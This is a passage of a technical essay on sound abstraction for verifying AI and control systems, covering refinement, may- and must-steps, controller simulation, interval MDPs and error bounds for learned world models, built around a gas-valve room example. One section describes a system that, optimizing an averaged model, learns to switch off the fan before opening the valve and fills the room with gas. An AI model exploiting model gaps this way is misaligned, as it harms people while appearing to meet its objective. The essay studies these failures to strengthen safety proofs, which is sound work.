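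In all 24, the abstract refutation can be exponentially longer. The proof uses two unrelated puzzles, in each of which n + 1 pigeons must be put in n holes, one pigeon to a hole. Refuting such a puzzle by resolution takes a number of steps exponential in n. If one puzzle has two holes and the other has many, a solver can quickly refute the pair by refuting the small one. But if the abstraction makes the small puzzle solvable, for example by ignoring that a pigeon fills a hole, the solver has to refute the large one.

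These results matter less for a safety proof than for planning. They concern plans of a fixed length and the shortest possible refutation, which a real solver may never find. A verifier of a safe system has to show that no path of any length leads to a bad state, and distance estimates can't guide it to a bad state when no such path exists. The verifier's search is often closer to that of Mips.BDD, which gained the most.

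Circuits and programs also tend to contain much more irrelevant detail than planning problems. Hoffmann and Sabharwal give the example of a circuit that adds two numbers, where proving that the sum is odd exactly when only one input is odd requires just the last bit of each input and the part of the circuit that handles those bits. They think such modularity is typical of control structures that people design, whereas planning problems more often describe physical situations, in which more details interact.

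One of their experiments supports the idea that proofs of absence are different. Optical Telegraph is a planning problem adapted from model checking, in which several stations can block one another. Each station has an elaborate internal procedure for exchanging data. They changed the rules so that the stations could never all block, which made the problem unsolvable. Ignoring the internal procedure then saved a huge amount of time. The procedure had no effect on whether the stations could all block, although in the original problem it did affect how many steps it took them to do so. The small projections that Bäckström and colleagues used to prove problems unsolvable fit the same pattern.

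A world model for an AI system would probably contain both designed control logic and a physical environment that nobody designed. The benefit of refinement would then depend on how much of the environment the safety property involves.

### When a neural network chooses the actions

Domshlak and colleagues first wanted to try predicate abstraction, which is common in software verification, but doubted that it would help to find plans. Each abstract state in a predicate abstraction records whether certain conditions, called predicates, are true. For example, it may record that the fuel is below 10 without recording the exact amount. Hoffmann later used the method with other colleagues to check plans made by a neural network.

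These networks are action policies, which take a state as input and return the next action. The proofs so far have covered every action that the preconditions allow. Fixing the policy leaves far fewer paths, so a system can be safe with one network and unsafe with another. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) build an abstract model that contains only steps the policy may take. They use the rule for existential abstraction but count a concrete step from state s by action o only if π(s) = o, where π(s) is the action the network chooses in s. A safety proof therefore carries over to the concrete system under that policy. The extra condition makes each abstract step harder to compute, because the tool must check whether the network chooses o anywhere in a possibly infinite set of states. It does this with an SMT solver,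 which works like a SAT solver but also handles arithmetic. The solver calls are slow, so the tool first tries easier, relaxed tests that can make a call unnecessary. These tests were essential in practice. With them, the method could outperform both listing the states one by one and checking only paths up to a fixed length.

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out several limits of this method. It needs full access to the network and a formal model of the problem, most of its optimizations work only for networks built from ReLU units (a simple and common type of artificial neuron), and, most importantly, a person has to supply the predicates.

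*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) removed the last limit by using CEGAR to find the predicates. This required handling a new kind of spurious counterexample, in which the environment allows every step on an abstract path but the network would never choose those actions.

This can happen in version A of the room. Suppose a network's inputs also include whether it is night. By day it always chooses "start". At night it chooses "save" if the fan is on and "open" if it is off. In this example it is always day. If the abstraction drops the time of day, the abstract model contains the path "save, open", because the network makes these choices at night. Replaying the two actions in the room produces gas, so the error looks real. But by day the network would have chosen "start", and the fan would have kept running. Refinement has to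 add "it is night", although no precondition or effect in the room mentions it. A cone of influence computed from the room's actions alone would also leave it out, even though any input to the network can affect which actions it chooses.

Vinzent and colleagues give two methods for detecting and removing such counterexamples. Both look at the particular states involved, so the solver doesn't have to check the whole path at once. They compared their tool with nuXmv, a leading general model checker, on the same problems, and report that only their approach proved any policy safe in the experiments. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (2023), Vinzent, Wu and colleagues later chose predicates to suit the particular network.

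Most verification of learned policies still avoids long paths. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), the most mature tools check one decision at a time, without checking what happens afterwards. A typical check proves that a robot with an obstacle directly ahead never chooses to drive forward, even if its sensor readings are slightly off.

In version A, such a check could prove that a network never chooses "open" while the fan is off. That would prove the room is safe, because gas can't enter any other way, but someone first has to work this out from the model. The check can also reject safe networks. A network that never chooses "save" keeps the fan running, so it is safe even if it would open the valve with the fan off. To prove this, a verifier has to show that the fan is never off, which requires reasoning about whole paths.

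## Proving that the system can act, as well as that it does no harm

Many guarantees are about what someone can do, for example that an operator can always shut the system down safely, or that a controller always has a safe action available. An over-approximation can't prove such a guarantee, because the required action may be available only in the abstract model.

Suppose the valve in the gas-valve room also feeds an emergency generator, and the engineers want to prove that whenever the valve is shut, someone can open it at once. This is false in version B. After "save", the fan is off in state (0, 0, 0), and the interlock blocks "open" until someone starts it. If the engineers drop the fan variable f, the abstract state (0, 0) stands for both (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Existential abstraction includes the "open" step from (0, 0) to (1, 0), because that step is possible when the fan is on.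 The false claim therefore holds in the abstract model, even though the engineers can use the same model to prove correctly that there is never gas.

### May-steps and must-steps

Existential abstraction consists of may-steps, which at least one of the concrete states represented by an abstract state can take. Proving that someone can act requires must-steps, which all of those concrete states can take. A path of must-steps has a matching concrete path from every concrete state represented by its first abstract state, because whichever concrete state one step reaches, the next step can be taken from there.

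In version B without f, "shut", "save" and "start" give must-steps wherever they are available, but "open" gives only may-steps. Srivastava and colleagues call an abstraction that has only must-steps a forall-exists abstraction. They prove that such an abstraction is always Markovian, so applying its actions one at a time never adds an outcome that the whole sequence can't produce.

A model can also contain both may-steps and must-steps. In 1988, Kim Larsen and Bent Thomsen's *A modal process logic* introduced a logic for specifying systems whose parts run at the same time. That same year, they developed models with both kinds of step, called modal transition systems, which were originally used for specification. Every implementation has to include the must-steps and can include or omit the other may-steps. *Extending Modal Transition Systems with Structured Labels* (Bauer, Juhl and colleagues)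 gives the example of a vending machine. The specification allows the machine to accept a coin and, if it does, requires it to dispense a drink. One possible implementation gives tea for one euro and coffee for two.

Under Bauer and colleagues' definition, a detailed model refines a coarser one if every may-step in the detailed model has a matching may-step in the coarser one, and every must-step in the coarser model has a matching must-step in the detailed one. Adding detail therefore removes doubtful steps or turns them into must-steps. If an engineer splits (0, 0) by the state of the fan, "open" becomes a must-step where the fan is on and disappears where it is off.

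### Yes, no and unknown

With both may-steps and must-steps, a verifier can answer yes, no, or unknown. If the claim is that some path leads to a certain state, the answer is yes if a path of must-steps leads there, no if no path of may-steps does, and unknown otherwise. If the claim is that no path leads there, the yes and no answers are swapped. A yes or no answer is also true of the concrete model.

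For version B with the fan dropped, this gives:

| Claim | Answer in the abstract model | Truth in version B |
|---|---|---|
| There is never gas | Yes | True |
| From every reachable state, someone can shut the valve at once | Yes | True |
| From the initial state, someone can open the valve at once | Unknown | True |
| Whenever the valve is shut, someone can open it at once | Unknown | False |

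The second claim needs may-steps to cover every state the room could reach, and must-steps to show that "shut" works in each of them. A claim that a system can always be shut down has the same form, which is why existential abstraction alone couldn't prove the earlier claim that a reset can always be reached.

The last two claims get the same answer because both depend on the same may-step by "open". Only the fan's state determines which of them is true, so a verifier has to add that variable back to the model.

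An outcome can also be certain even when no path of must-steps leads to it. In version B, "start" followed by "open" always opens the valve, whether or not the fan was already on. But "start" leads from (0, 0) back to (0, 0), where "open" is still only a may-step, so no path of must-steps shows that the valve will open. If the engineer combines the two actions into one, the combined action gives a must-step from (0, 0) to (1, 0).

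Planning researchers sometimes avoid unknown answers by requiring a closer match between the detailed and abstract models. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) defines sound abstraction by a bisimulation between the two. An agent can then plan with abstract actions and be sure that it can refine and execute them. As in hardware verification, requiring such a close match rules out many simplifications.

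### Who chooses the outcome

When an abstract action has several possible outcomes, a proof that an agent can reach a goal also depends on who chooses among them. With demonic nondeterminism, the environment chooses, so the agent's plan has to work for every outcome. With angelic nondeterminism, the agent chooses, so the plan only has to work for one.

Srivastava and colleagues show what happens if a model treats the two alike. In their example, a robot arm places a block at a location, approaching from the left or the right. The direction is an argument of the action, and the gripper ends up on the side it came from. If an engineer drops the predicate that distinguishes left from right, then under the rewriting rules described earlier, the gripper may or may not end up on the left, and may or may not end up on the right.

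If the goal is to have the block in place and the gripper on its left, no plan in this model is guaranteed to succeed, even one that reacts to each outcome. The task therefore looks unsolvable, although the robot only has to approach from the left. The model is still an over-approximation and sound for safety properties, but it fails here because it treats the robot's choice of side as the environment's. Srivastava and colleagues instead make the side an angelic choice, meaning one the robot gets to make.

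Angelic choice isn't always right. If, in the same model, the engineer instead drops the fact that the gripper is holding the block, placing the block may or may not move it, depending on whether the robot picked it up earlier. The robot can no longer choose that when it places the block.

Their general rule handles both cases. For each choice of arguments, it collects the outcomes in all the concrete states the abstract state stands for. The choice between these collections is angelic because the agent picks the arguments, while the choice within a collection is demonic because the agent may not know which concrete state it is in. They prove that the choice is purely angelic if the dropped predicate, such as whether a given direction is left, has the same value in every state.

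Computing the collections can take too much computation. For example, whether a newly placed block obstructs another depends on their shapes and positions. If obstructions are demonic, blocks can end up obstructing each other in a circle, and no plan is guaranteed to work. If they are angelic, someone has to work out the geometry of every possible placement in advance. Srivastava and colleagues suggest marking such effects as undetermined. The description then includes only the fact that the action may create obstructions, and a separate program can work out which ones. The rest of the description contains only guaranteed effects.

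### Optimistic and pessimistic descriptions

Angelic nondeterminism in planning comes from work by Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe in 2007. They studied planners that start with high-level actions, such as "get the valve open", and then replace each one with a sequence of basic actions. Several sequences may be suitable, and the planner chooses one, so they described a high-level action by the set of states that at least one of its sequences can reach.

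This set is often hard to compute exactly, so Marthi, Russell and Wolfe bound it from both sides. An optimistic description includes every state in the set and possibly others. A pessimistic description includes only states in the set, but possibly not all of them. The agent still chooses the sequence in the pessimistic case, so "pessimistic" here doesn't mean demonic.

The planner combines the descriptions of successive actions to find out where a whole high-level plan can lead:

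- If the pessimistic set contains a goal state, the plan can succeed. The planner can commit to it and fill in the details later, so accepted plans always have the downward refinement property.
- If the optimistic set contains no goal state, the plan can't succeed, and the planner discards it without looking at any details.
- Otherwise, the planner replaces a high-level action with more detailed ones and tries again.

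In version B, "get the valve open" could stand for "open" alone or for "start, open". The second sequence works from both concrete states that (0, 0) represents, so a pessimistic description can include (1, 0). This proves that the agent can open the valve. Proving that the agent can't let gas in requires an optimistic description that contains no state with gas, because a pessimistic one may leave out states that the agent can reach.

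### The rule for controllers

A controller chooses its own actions but not how the environment responds, so a proof that it can do its job has to underestimate what the controller can do and overestimate what the environment may do. Chatterjee and colleagues apply this rule to games in which player 1 tries to secure a reward and player 2 tries to prevent it. Player 1 has a move in an abstract state only if every concrete state it represents has a matching move, while player 2 has a move if at least one of those concrete states has a matching move. The reward in an abstract state is the lowest reward in any of its concrete states. Player 1 can therefore guarantee at least as much reward in the concrete game as in the abstract one.

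The general form of the rule is called alternating simulation. Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, define it as a game in which each round has four parts. For a controller, a relation between concrete and abstract states is an alternating simulation if the following holds whenever it matches a concrete state s with an abstract state a:

1. For every action u that the controller can take in a,
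2. there is an action w that it can take in s, such that
3. for every concrete state t that w can lead to from s,
4. there is an abstract state b that u can lead to from a, and the relation matches t with b.

The first two parts ensure that the controller has a concrete counterpart for each abstract action. The last two ensure that the abstract model includes every response the environment can make in the concrete model. If the relation also matches the initial states, and matched states agree on the facts used in a claim, then the controller can guarantee that claim in the concrete model whenever it can guarantee it in the abstract one.

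Comparing the paths of two models is not enough to show that the system can act. Alur and colleagues give an example with two processes that each control one yes/no variable. In a variant, one of the processes sets both variables whenever both are false. The two systems have the same joint behaviour, but that process can bring about more by itself in the variant. They also note that under traditional definitions of refinement, a component can pass the refinement check by constraining its environment, for example by refusing some inputs.

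The room shows what happens if either half of the rule is reversed. Suppose a controller operates the valve and someone else operates the fan. The claim is that whenever the valve is shut and there is no gas, the controller can open the valve in one step without letting gas in. This is false in both versions, because the fan may be off. In version A, which has no interlock, gas then enters, and in version B, the interlock blocks the action. With f dropped, the result depends on how the model treats "open" in (0, 0):

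| Treatment of "open" | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | Available, may let gas in: not proved | Unavailable: not proved |
| Overestimates the controller: an action is available if any concrete state allows it | Available, may let gas in: not proved | Available, lets no gas in: proved, but false |
| Underestimates the environment: the outcome with gas is missing | Available, lets no gas in: proved, but false | Unavailable: not proved |

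Each reversal gives a false proof in one version. If the outcome in version A were angelic, the controller could choose the outcome without gas, which would have the same effect as leaving gas out of the model.

We can also use the correct rule to prove that the controller can act. Suppose the controller also operates the fan, and nobody else can act between its steps. It can then take "start, open" as a single action from both concrete states that (0, 0) represents, and in either version the only result is (1, 0). This proves that the controller can safely open the valve whenever it is shut and there is no gas.

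Like over-approximation, the rule can leave true claims unproven. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues with eleven concrete states, player 1 can secure an average reward of 0.7, but in one abstraction of the game player 2 can hold her to 0.15. The next step is to use the counterexample to refine the abstract model. Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar (2003) explain in *Counterexample-guided Control* that a counterexample in control is a strategy with which the environment can defeat anything the controller tries, rather than a single path. Chatterjee and colleagues check whether player 2 could follow the strategy in the concrete game. If not, they split abstract states in which only some concrete states allow player 2's move, or in which some give player 1 a better move than the abstract game does.

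A proof can fail even when a working controller exists. *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* (de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, 2004) points out that traditional abstractions can prove that one player has a winning strategy, but can't prove the same for the other player. The paper's three-valued games preserve winning strategies for both, so an engineer can also use them to prove that a requirement is impossible to meet.

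### Controllers that can't see the dropped variable

Alternating simulation lets the concrete action depend on the concrete state, including the variables that the abstraction dropped. Suppose the valve has two shut-off buttons, one that works only while the fan is on and another only while it is off. An abstract model without the fan can still include the action "shut off", because one of the buttons works in every concrete state. But a controller without a fan sensor lacks the information to select the right button.

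This matters in control engineering. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) describes a common method. Engineers replace a physical system, which often has infinitely many states, with a finite abstract model. They compute a controller for that model, for example with Dijkstra's graph-search algorithm, and then convert it into a controller for the physical system. Alternating simulation guarantees that the conversion is possible, but finding the right concrete actions can take a lot of computation. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) adds that the resulting controller may need full information about the concrete state.

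That paper proposes a stronger condition, the feedback refinement relation, which requires the same action to work in every concrete state that an abstract state represents. The controller then only needs to know the current abstract state and can copy the abstract controller's action. Calbert and colleagues note that this simplicity limits engineers to controllers with piecewise constant output. Other relations allow the output to depend on more of the concrete state. Calbert and colleagues prove that each relation they study holds exactly when a particular way of connecting the abstract controller to the physical system works for every abstract controller.

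The two-button shut-off fails the stronger condition because no single button works in both states. The combined action "start, open" meets it because the same two actions open the valve safely whether the fan was on or off.

Researchers who verify systems of several agents face the same problem when the agents can't observe everything. In *Agent-based Abstractions for Verifying Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Imperfect Information*, Belardinelli and Lomuscio use must-strategies to underestimate what agents can achieve and may-strategies to overestimate it. In *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems*, Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone consider agents that also remember everything they have observed. They abstract such a system into one where the agents have perfect information, while preserving the three-valued answers. If the answer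 for the abstract system is unknown, the verifier has to refine the abstraction.

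## Dropping a variable from a model with probabilities

A safety proof that allows for every possible outcome can fail because of one that almost never happens. If the model includes probabilities, an engineer can try to prove a weaker claim instead, such as that the chance of gas in the room stays below some limit. But if she drops a variable, she has to decide what probabilities to give the outcomes that depended on it. She can average over the variable, using how often it took each value in the past, or bound the probability of each outcome over all the values the variable might take.

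### Averaging over the fan or bounding it

In version A of the gas-valve room, which has no interlock, opening the valve lets gas in if the fan is off. Suppose an engineer drops the fan variable f again, and the fan was off in 1% of recorded openings. Averaging gives an abstract model in which "open" leads from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where there is gas, with probability 0.01 and to (1, 0) with probability 0.99. Over ten independent openings, the chance of gas at least once is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%.

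To bound the chance of gas instead, the engineer needs a limit on that chance that holds at every opening, whatever happened before it. If the limit is 5%, the chance that all ten openings release no gas is at least 0.95^10, so the chance of gas is at most about 40.1%.

| Model of "open" | Chance of gas in ten openings | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 1% | 9.6% | The fan is off as often as in the past, and the openings are independent |
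| Upper bound of 5% | At most 40.1% | At every opening, whatever happened before, the chance that the fan is off is at most 5% |
| Bound over both values of f | At most 100% | Nothing |

Neither of the first two rows holds if a system can choose "save". It can switch the fan off and then open the valve, which lets gas in with probability 1. The 1% reflects how people used to run the room, and a new system may run it differently. The 5% limit could hold in a room where the system can't control the fan.

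Averaging is therefore unsound when the system's actions influence the dropped variable. Dependence between the openings is a smaller problem, because if each opening really has a 1% chance of letting gas in, the total chance can't exceed 10%, however the openings are related.

This can go wrong even if the system isn't trying to fill the room with gas. Suppose it gets one reward for opening the valve and another for saving power. In the averaged model, "save" reduces the power bill and has no effect on gas, so the best policy is to save before every opening. Under this policy, the averaged model still gives each opening a 1% chance of gas, but in the concrete model the first opening fills the room with gas. A system that is better at optimizing for the averaged model is more likely to find this policy.

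Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, construct a similar case for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. From its starting state, the agent reaches state 2 with probability 1 − ε and state 3 with probability ε, but its internal representation merges the two. One action earns 2 in state 2 and loses 2/ε in state 3. The agent tries this action so rarely that it may have seen only the gain, and so had no reason to tell the two states apart. If it then always takes the action, with ε = 0.1, it gains 2 in 90% of runs and loses 20 in the other 10%, for an average loss of 0.2.

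Their remedy is to limit how much the agent can change its policy at once. For some constant C between 1 and 2, the new probability of each action must lie between 2 − C times and C times the old one. With C = 1.5, an action that the agent takes 1% of the time in some state can rise to at most 1.5% in one update. They prove that in finite models, under some further conditions, policies updated this way keep improving and converge to the best one. But this result concerns the average reward, so it doesn't by itself limit the chance of a rare disaster.

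### Sound abstraction with probabilities

Dalrymple and colleagues define a sound abstraction for models with probabilities in a footnote. Write ΔX for the set of probability distributions over X, and PA for the set of all subsets of A. The definition has three ingredients:

- The concrete dynamics f: X → ΔX gives, for each concrete state, the probabilities of the next concrete states.
- The relation a: X → PA gives, for each concrete state, the abstract states that describe it.
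- The abstract dynamics g: A → ΔA gives, for each abstract state, the probabilities of the next abstract states.

The abstraction is sound if "f, then a" ⪯ "a, then g". On the left, the system takes a concrete step and we describe the result in abstract terms. On the right, we describe the current state in abstract terms and then take an abstract step. ⪯ means that the right side must cover the left. Without probabilities, this is the usual requirement that every concrete step has a corresponding abstract step. The footnote doesn't explain what ⪯ means for probabilities, but a natural reading is that the abstract model must allow the distribution that the concrete step produces.

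The averaged room fails this test. In the concrete state with the valve shut and the fan off, "open" leads to gas with probability 1, but in the abstract state (0, 0) the probability is only 0.01. A correct average probability isn't enough, because the requirement applies to each concrete state separately.

No single distribution for "open" in (0, 0) would pass, because the probability of gas would have to be 0 for one concrete state and 1 for the other. The abstract model therefore has to allow a set of distributions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and in a way people can understand. The world model would specify a class of possible behaviours, each of which may be random, and the verifier would check the safety specification for every one. An engineer can treat the fan the same way.

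### Interval Markov decision processes

The standard model that combines choices with probabilities is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In each state someone chooses an action, and the action determines a probability distribution over next states. An interval MDP gives each of these probabilities a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value. To merge several concrete states into one abstract state, the engineer sets the limits for each next abstract state to the smallest and largest probability that any of the merged states has of leading to it.

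The verifier then assumes the worst distribution that fits the limits and adds up to 1. For the room with the 5% limit, let uₖ be the highest possible chance of gas within k openings. Then u₀ = 0 and

uₖ₊₁ = 0.05 + 0.95 uₖ,

because the next opening either brings gas or leaves k more openings. This gives 5%, 9.75% and 14.3% for the first three openings and 40.1% for ten.

Intervals can allow distributions outside the set they summarise. Suppose there are four possible next states, W, X, Y and Z, with gas in W and Y. One concrete state leads to W or X with probability 0.5 each, and another leads to Y or Z with probability 0.5 each. The chance of gas is 0.5 from either state. If the engineer merges these two states, each of the four next states gets an interval from 0 to 0.5. The verifier must then also allow W and Y with probability 0.5 each, which makes gas certain.

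Despite this, interval MDPs suit the guaranteed safe AI proposal well. A finite interval MDP can provide the kind of probability bound that Dalrymple and colleagues accept as a guarantee, even when the concrete model has infinitely many states. If the bound is too loose, the only harm is that the verifier rejects a policy that may have been safe.

Tighter bounds usually take more computing time. Dividing each of the six quantities in a drone's three-dimensional position and velocity into 10 ranges gives a million abstract states, and dividing each into 20 gives 64 million. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls interval MDPs a useful class of models but describes scaling to large systems as a central difficulty for formal abstractions. It also describes measuring the difference between the abstract and concrete models and adjusting the specification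 to account for it. For example, if the abstract position could be wrong by up to 10 cm, the verifier could require the drone to stay 10 cm further from every wall.

Engineers can also estimate the intervals from data. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) learns an interval MDP from noisy observations, which can come from a simulator whose code nobody has inspected. The guarantees are "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning they hold with a chosen confidence over the random sample. The method needs an upper bound on the system's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the next state can change when the current state changes slightly.

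*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows how such an assumption affects the result. In one of its two procedures, known linear dynamics determine which transitions exist, so the data are needed only to estimate their probabilities. With enough samples, every probability is then either exactly zero or in an interval that excludes zero. The other procedure relies on a Lipschitz bound, which can enlarge the set of reachable states enough to add transitions nobody observed. The probability intervals for these transitions start at zero, so the verifier can't determine whether they are possible.

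An interval estimated from data may cover only sampling error. If the fan was off in 10 of 1,000 recorded openings, a standard 95% confidence interval for the long-run share is about 0.5% to 1.8%, but that share is an average over the old operators' openings. A system that chooses "save" before opening the valve has a 100% chance of letting gas in, and more records of the old operators wouldn't reveal that.

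### Refining a model with probabilities

*A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) avoids the looseness of intervals by keeping the distributions separate. An abstract state has a transition for each transition of each concrete state it represents, and a property counts as proved only if it holds whichever transitions are chosen. In the example with W, X, Y and Z, the highest chance of gas stays at 0.5.

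Refinement is harder here because a single path often isn't enough to show that a claim is false. The chance of gas can exceed 10% even if no single path to gas has a probability above 1%. As a counterexample, Chadha and Viswanathan use a small MDP that violates the safety property, together with a record of how its states match those of the abstract model. They show that three simpler kinds of counterexample (collections of paths, tree-shaped models and models without choices) can't represent every violation of the safety properties they consider.

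Finding the smallest such MDP is NP-complete, but a simple polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimal one, meaning that removing any state or transition would remove the violation. The verifier then checks whether the concrete system can reproduce all of this MDP's behaviour, using only matches consistent with the record, and refines the abstraction if it can't.

Suppose the claim about the room is that the chance of gas is at most 10%. With f dropped, "open" has two transitions from (0, 0), one for each state of the fan. The transition for the stopped fan is a spurious counterexample, and refinement then leads to the real counterexample, "save, open", as it did without probabilities.

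Planning researchers use a similar loop to find cheap policies. Their older method pretends that the planner can choose the outcome of every random action. If an action costs 1 and works one time in ten, this method estimates a cost of 1, although the expected cost of repeating it until it works is 10. In 2023, Klößner, Seipp and Steinmetz, in *Cartesian Abstractions and Saturated Cost Partitioning in Probabilistic Planning*, extended Cartesian abstraction, in which each abstract state lists the possible values of every variable, so that it keeps the probabilities. For each concrete transition with distribution δ, the abstract transition has the distribution

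σ[δ](s′) = Σ δ(s), summed over all concrete states s that s′ represents.

This sum adds up the outcomes of a single concrete transition, without averaging over the concrete states from which the action might start. Each of these states contributes its own abstract transition, and the planner may pick the most favourable one. Every concrete solution therefore has an abstract equivalent, and the lowest expected cost in the abstract model is never higher than the true one.

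The refinement loop works like Seipp and Helmert's, except that it follows the best abstract policy through every possible outcome instead of replaying a single plan. If it finds no flaw, the policy is optimal. Splitting a state could in principle turn one abstract transition into exponentially many, but Klößner and colleagues show that at most two of these are possible, and that a program can find them efficiently. In their experiments, the new cost estimates were much more informative than Cartesian estimates that ignore probabilities.

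A verifier can use this kind of abstraction to find an upper bound on the chance of reaching a bad state. Because the abstract model can match everything the concrete one does, its highest chance of reaching a bad state is at least as high as the concrete model's. This calculation assumes the choice between concrete states that is worst for safety, as a safety proof should.

### What a learned model leaves out

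The discussion so far assumes that an engineer chooses which variables to drop. In a learned world model, training determines this instead. A neural network called an encoder typically compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers called a latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The model is trained to predict observations or rewards, so it may discard a variable that matters only for the safety specification. It also can't keep a variable that the observations never revealed.

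In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax went above 72°C. They trained one world model on ordinary colour images and another on colour and thermal images, and used each to build a safety filter that could override the robot's normal actions. In 20 trials, the filter with thermal images always lifted the pan, while the filter with only colour images failed to 85% of the time.

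Classification accuracy understated the problem. A simple classifier on the encoded colour images was right 87% of the time about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 97% for thermal images. But the colour images removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about safety, while the thermal images removed about 80%.

The second experiment involved pouring from an opaque bottle that might contain rice. In the training data, half the bottles were empty. Colour images don't show whether the bottle is empty, so until rice comes out, a model that uses only these images can do little better than average over the two cases. Kim and colleagues ran 50 trials with a full bottle. For more than half of the movements that then caused a spill, the colour-only model had put the probability of a spill below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once.

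They then replaced the optimistic average with a cautious limit on the predicted probability of a spill. They used 50 recorded spills to set the limit for each filter so that it should let through only about 12% of the movements that cause a spill. The limit was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. With full bottles, both robots then spilled in 14% of trials, so the cautious limit made up for the missing variable. But the colour-only robot refused many safe movements. With empty bottles, where pouring is harmless, it went ahead in 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the robot with touch.

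For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a third model to predict thermal images from colour images alone. The robot then lifted the pan in all 20 trials without a thermal camera. It still couldn't judge the temperature well, so it acted earlier than necessary and at more varied temperatures.

### Bounding the error of a learned model

*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) learns a finite latent model of an unknown environment and gives PAC bounds on how far the model's predicted values are from the real ones. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) learn such a model together with the policy and use it to estimate how likely an agent is to cross a room without hitting a moving obstacle. A planner then combines these estimates to choose a route through many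 rooms. The bound on the gap between predicted and real values depends on the model's average error.

A model's average error can be small even if its error is large in places the agent rarely visits. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange and colleagues give an example in which a model wrongly assigns a reward of 20 to a state in a rarely visited region where every real reward is negative. The mistake has almost no effect on the average error, but the best policy in the model goes straight to that region. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes a warehouse robot that discovers a rarely used shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it is used by forklifts that the robot has never seen. The paper argues that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume that the data distribution is fixed or that the agent has explored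 every state.

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, bound the error along a whole planned movement. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets limits on new errors from the sizes of past ones:

1. They compare the model's predictions with what actually happened in transitions held out from training, and give each error a score.
2. For a plan with T steps, they choose a limit that each new error should exceed with probability at most δ/T.
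3. The planner computes a "tube" of all the latent states the robot could reach if every error stays within the limit. It accepts a plan only if a learned classifier counts the whole tube as safe.

The chances of exceeding the limit at each of the T steps add up to at most δ, so the robot stays inside the tube with probability at least 1 − δ. The limit is finite only with at least T/δ − 1 held-out transitions. For δ = 5%, that is 299 for 15 steps and 19,999 for 1,000 steps.

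Nath and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated tasks, with 35 random combinations of start and goal for each. The table gives the share of runs that respected the safety constraint:

| Task | With the tube | With the constraint but no tube | With no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an arm without entering a forbidden range of joint angles | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Move a cube while keeping the gripper below 9 cm | 94.29% | 25% | 0% |
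| Move a rope around an obstacle | 100% | 77.78% | 54.29% |

The guarantee assumes that errors during operation are exchangeable with the held-out errors, roughly as if both came from the same source in random order. To make this plausible, Nath and colleagues collected the held-out transitions from runs with varied starts and goals. They also keep the tube within the region where most of the held-out latent states lie, though they note that the guarantee still depends on this assumption.

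Such a check can't detect a change in a variable that the latent state leaves out. Suppose a model of the gas-valve room drops the fan, and the fan was off in 1% of the held-out openings. A planner that chooses "save" before "open" starts from (0, 0), a familiar latent state. But every opening now happens with the fan off, so the error limit no longer holds with the stated probability. Even without this problem, the guarantee covers only whether the robot stays in the tube. Whether the tube is safe depends on the classifier, which has its own error rate and receives only what the encoder kept.

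*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) similarly acknowledges that its safety filter, even if computed perfectly, would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the failure classifier.

A worst-case bound is possible when the original system is known well enough to analyse. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) divides the inputs into regions and bounds the system's behaviour in each with a simpler formula. It then proves that a neural network stays close to the system throughout each region, subdividing regions as needed. The result holds for every input in the analysed range, including inputs no policy has visited. But the method needs a mathematical description of the system, which a robot that learns from camera images doesn't have.

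## Checking that a simplified model is sound

An engineer can simplify a model with a method that guarantees soundness, but an auditor may not know which method the engineer used, or whether the engineer simplified the model by hand. An auditor who has only the concrete model, the abstract model and a safety proof about the abstract one can still check the abstract model directly against the concrete one.

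The check needs a function h that gives the abstract state for each concrete state. If the engineer dropped some variables, h simply leaves them out. Three conditions have to hold:

1. If s is an initial concrete state, then h(s) is an initial abstract state.
2. If the concrete model has a step from s to t, then the abstract model has a step from h(s) to h(t).
3. If s is a bad concrete state, then h(s) is a bad abstract state.

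These are one half of the rules for existential abstraction, which say "if and only if". The proof that safety carries over used only this half, so it applies to any abstract model that meets the three conditions. Extra abstract steps may cause false alarms but don't fail the check. (A simulation relation can take the place of h.)

### One query for each action

Every concrete step belongs to some action, so the auditor can check the second condition one action at a time. Write x for the variables that the engineer kept, z for those dropped, and primes for values after the step. If a describes the concrete action and R′ the abstract steps, a solver looks for values that satisfy

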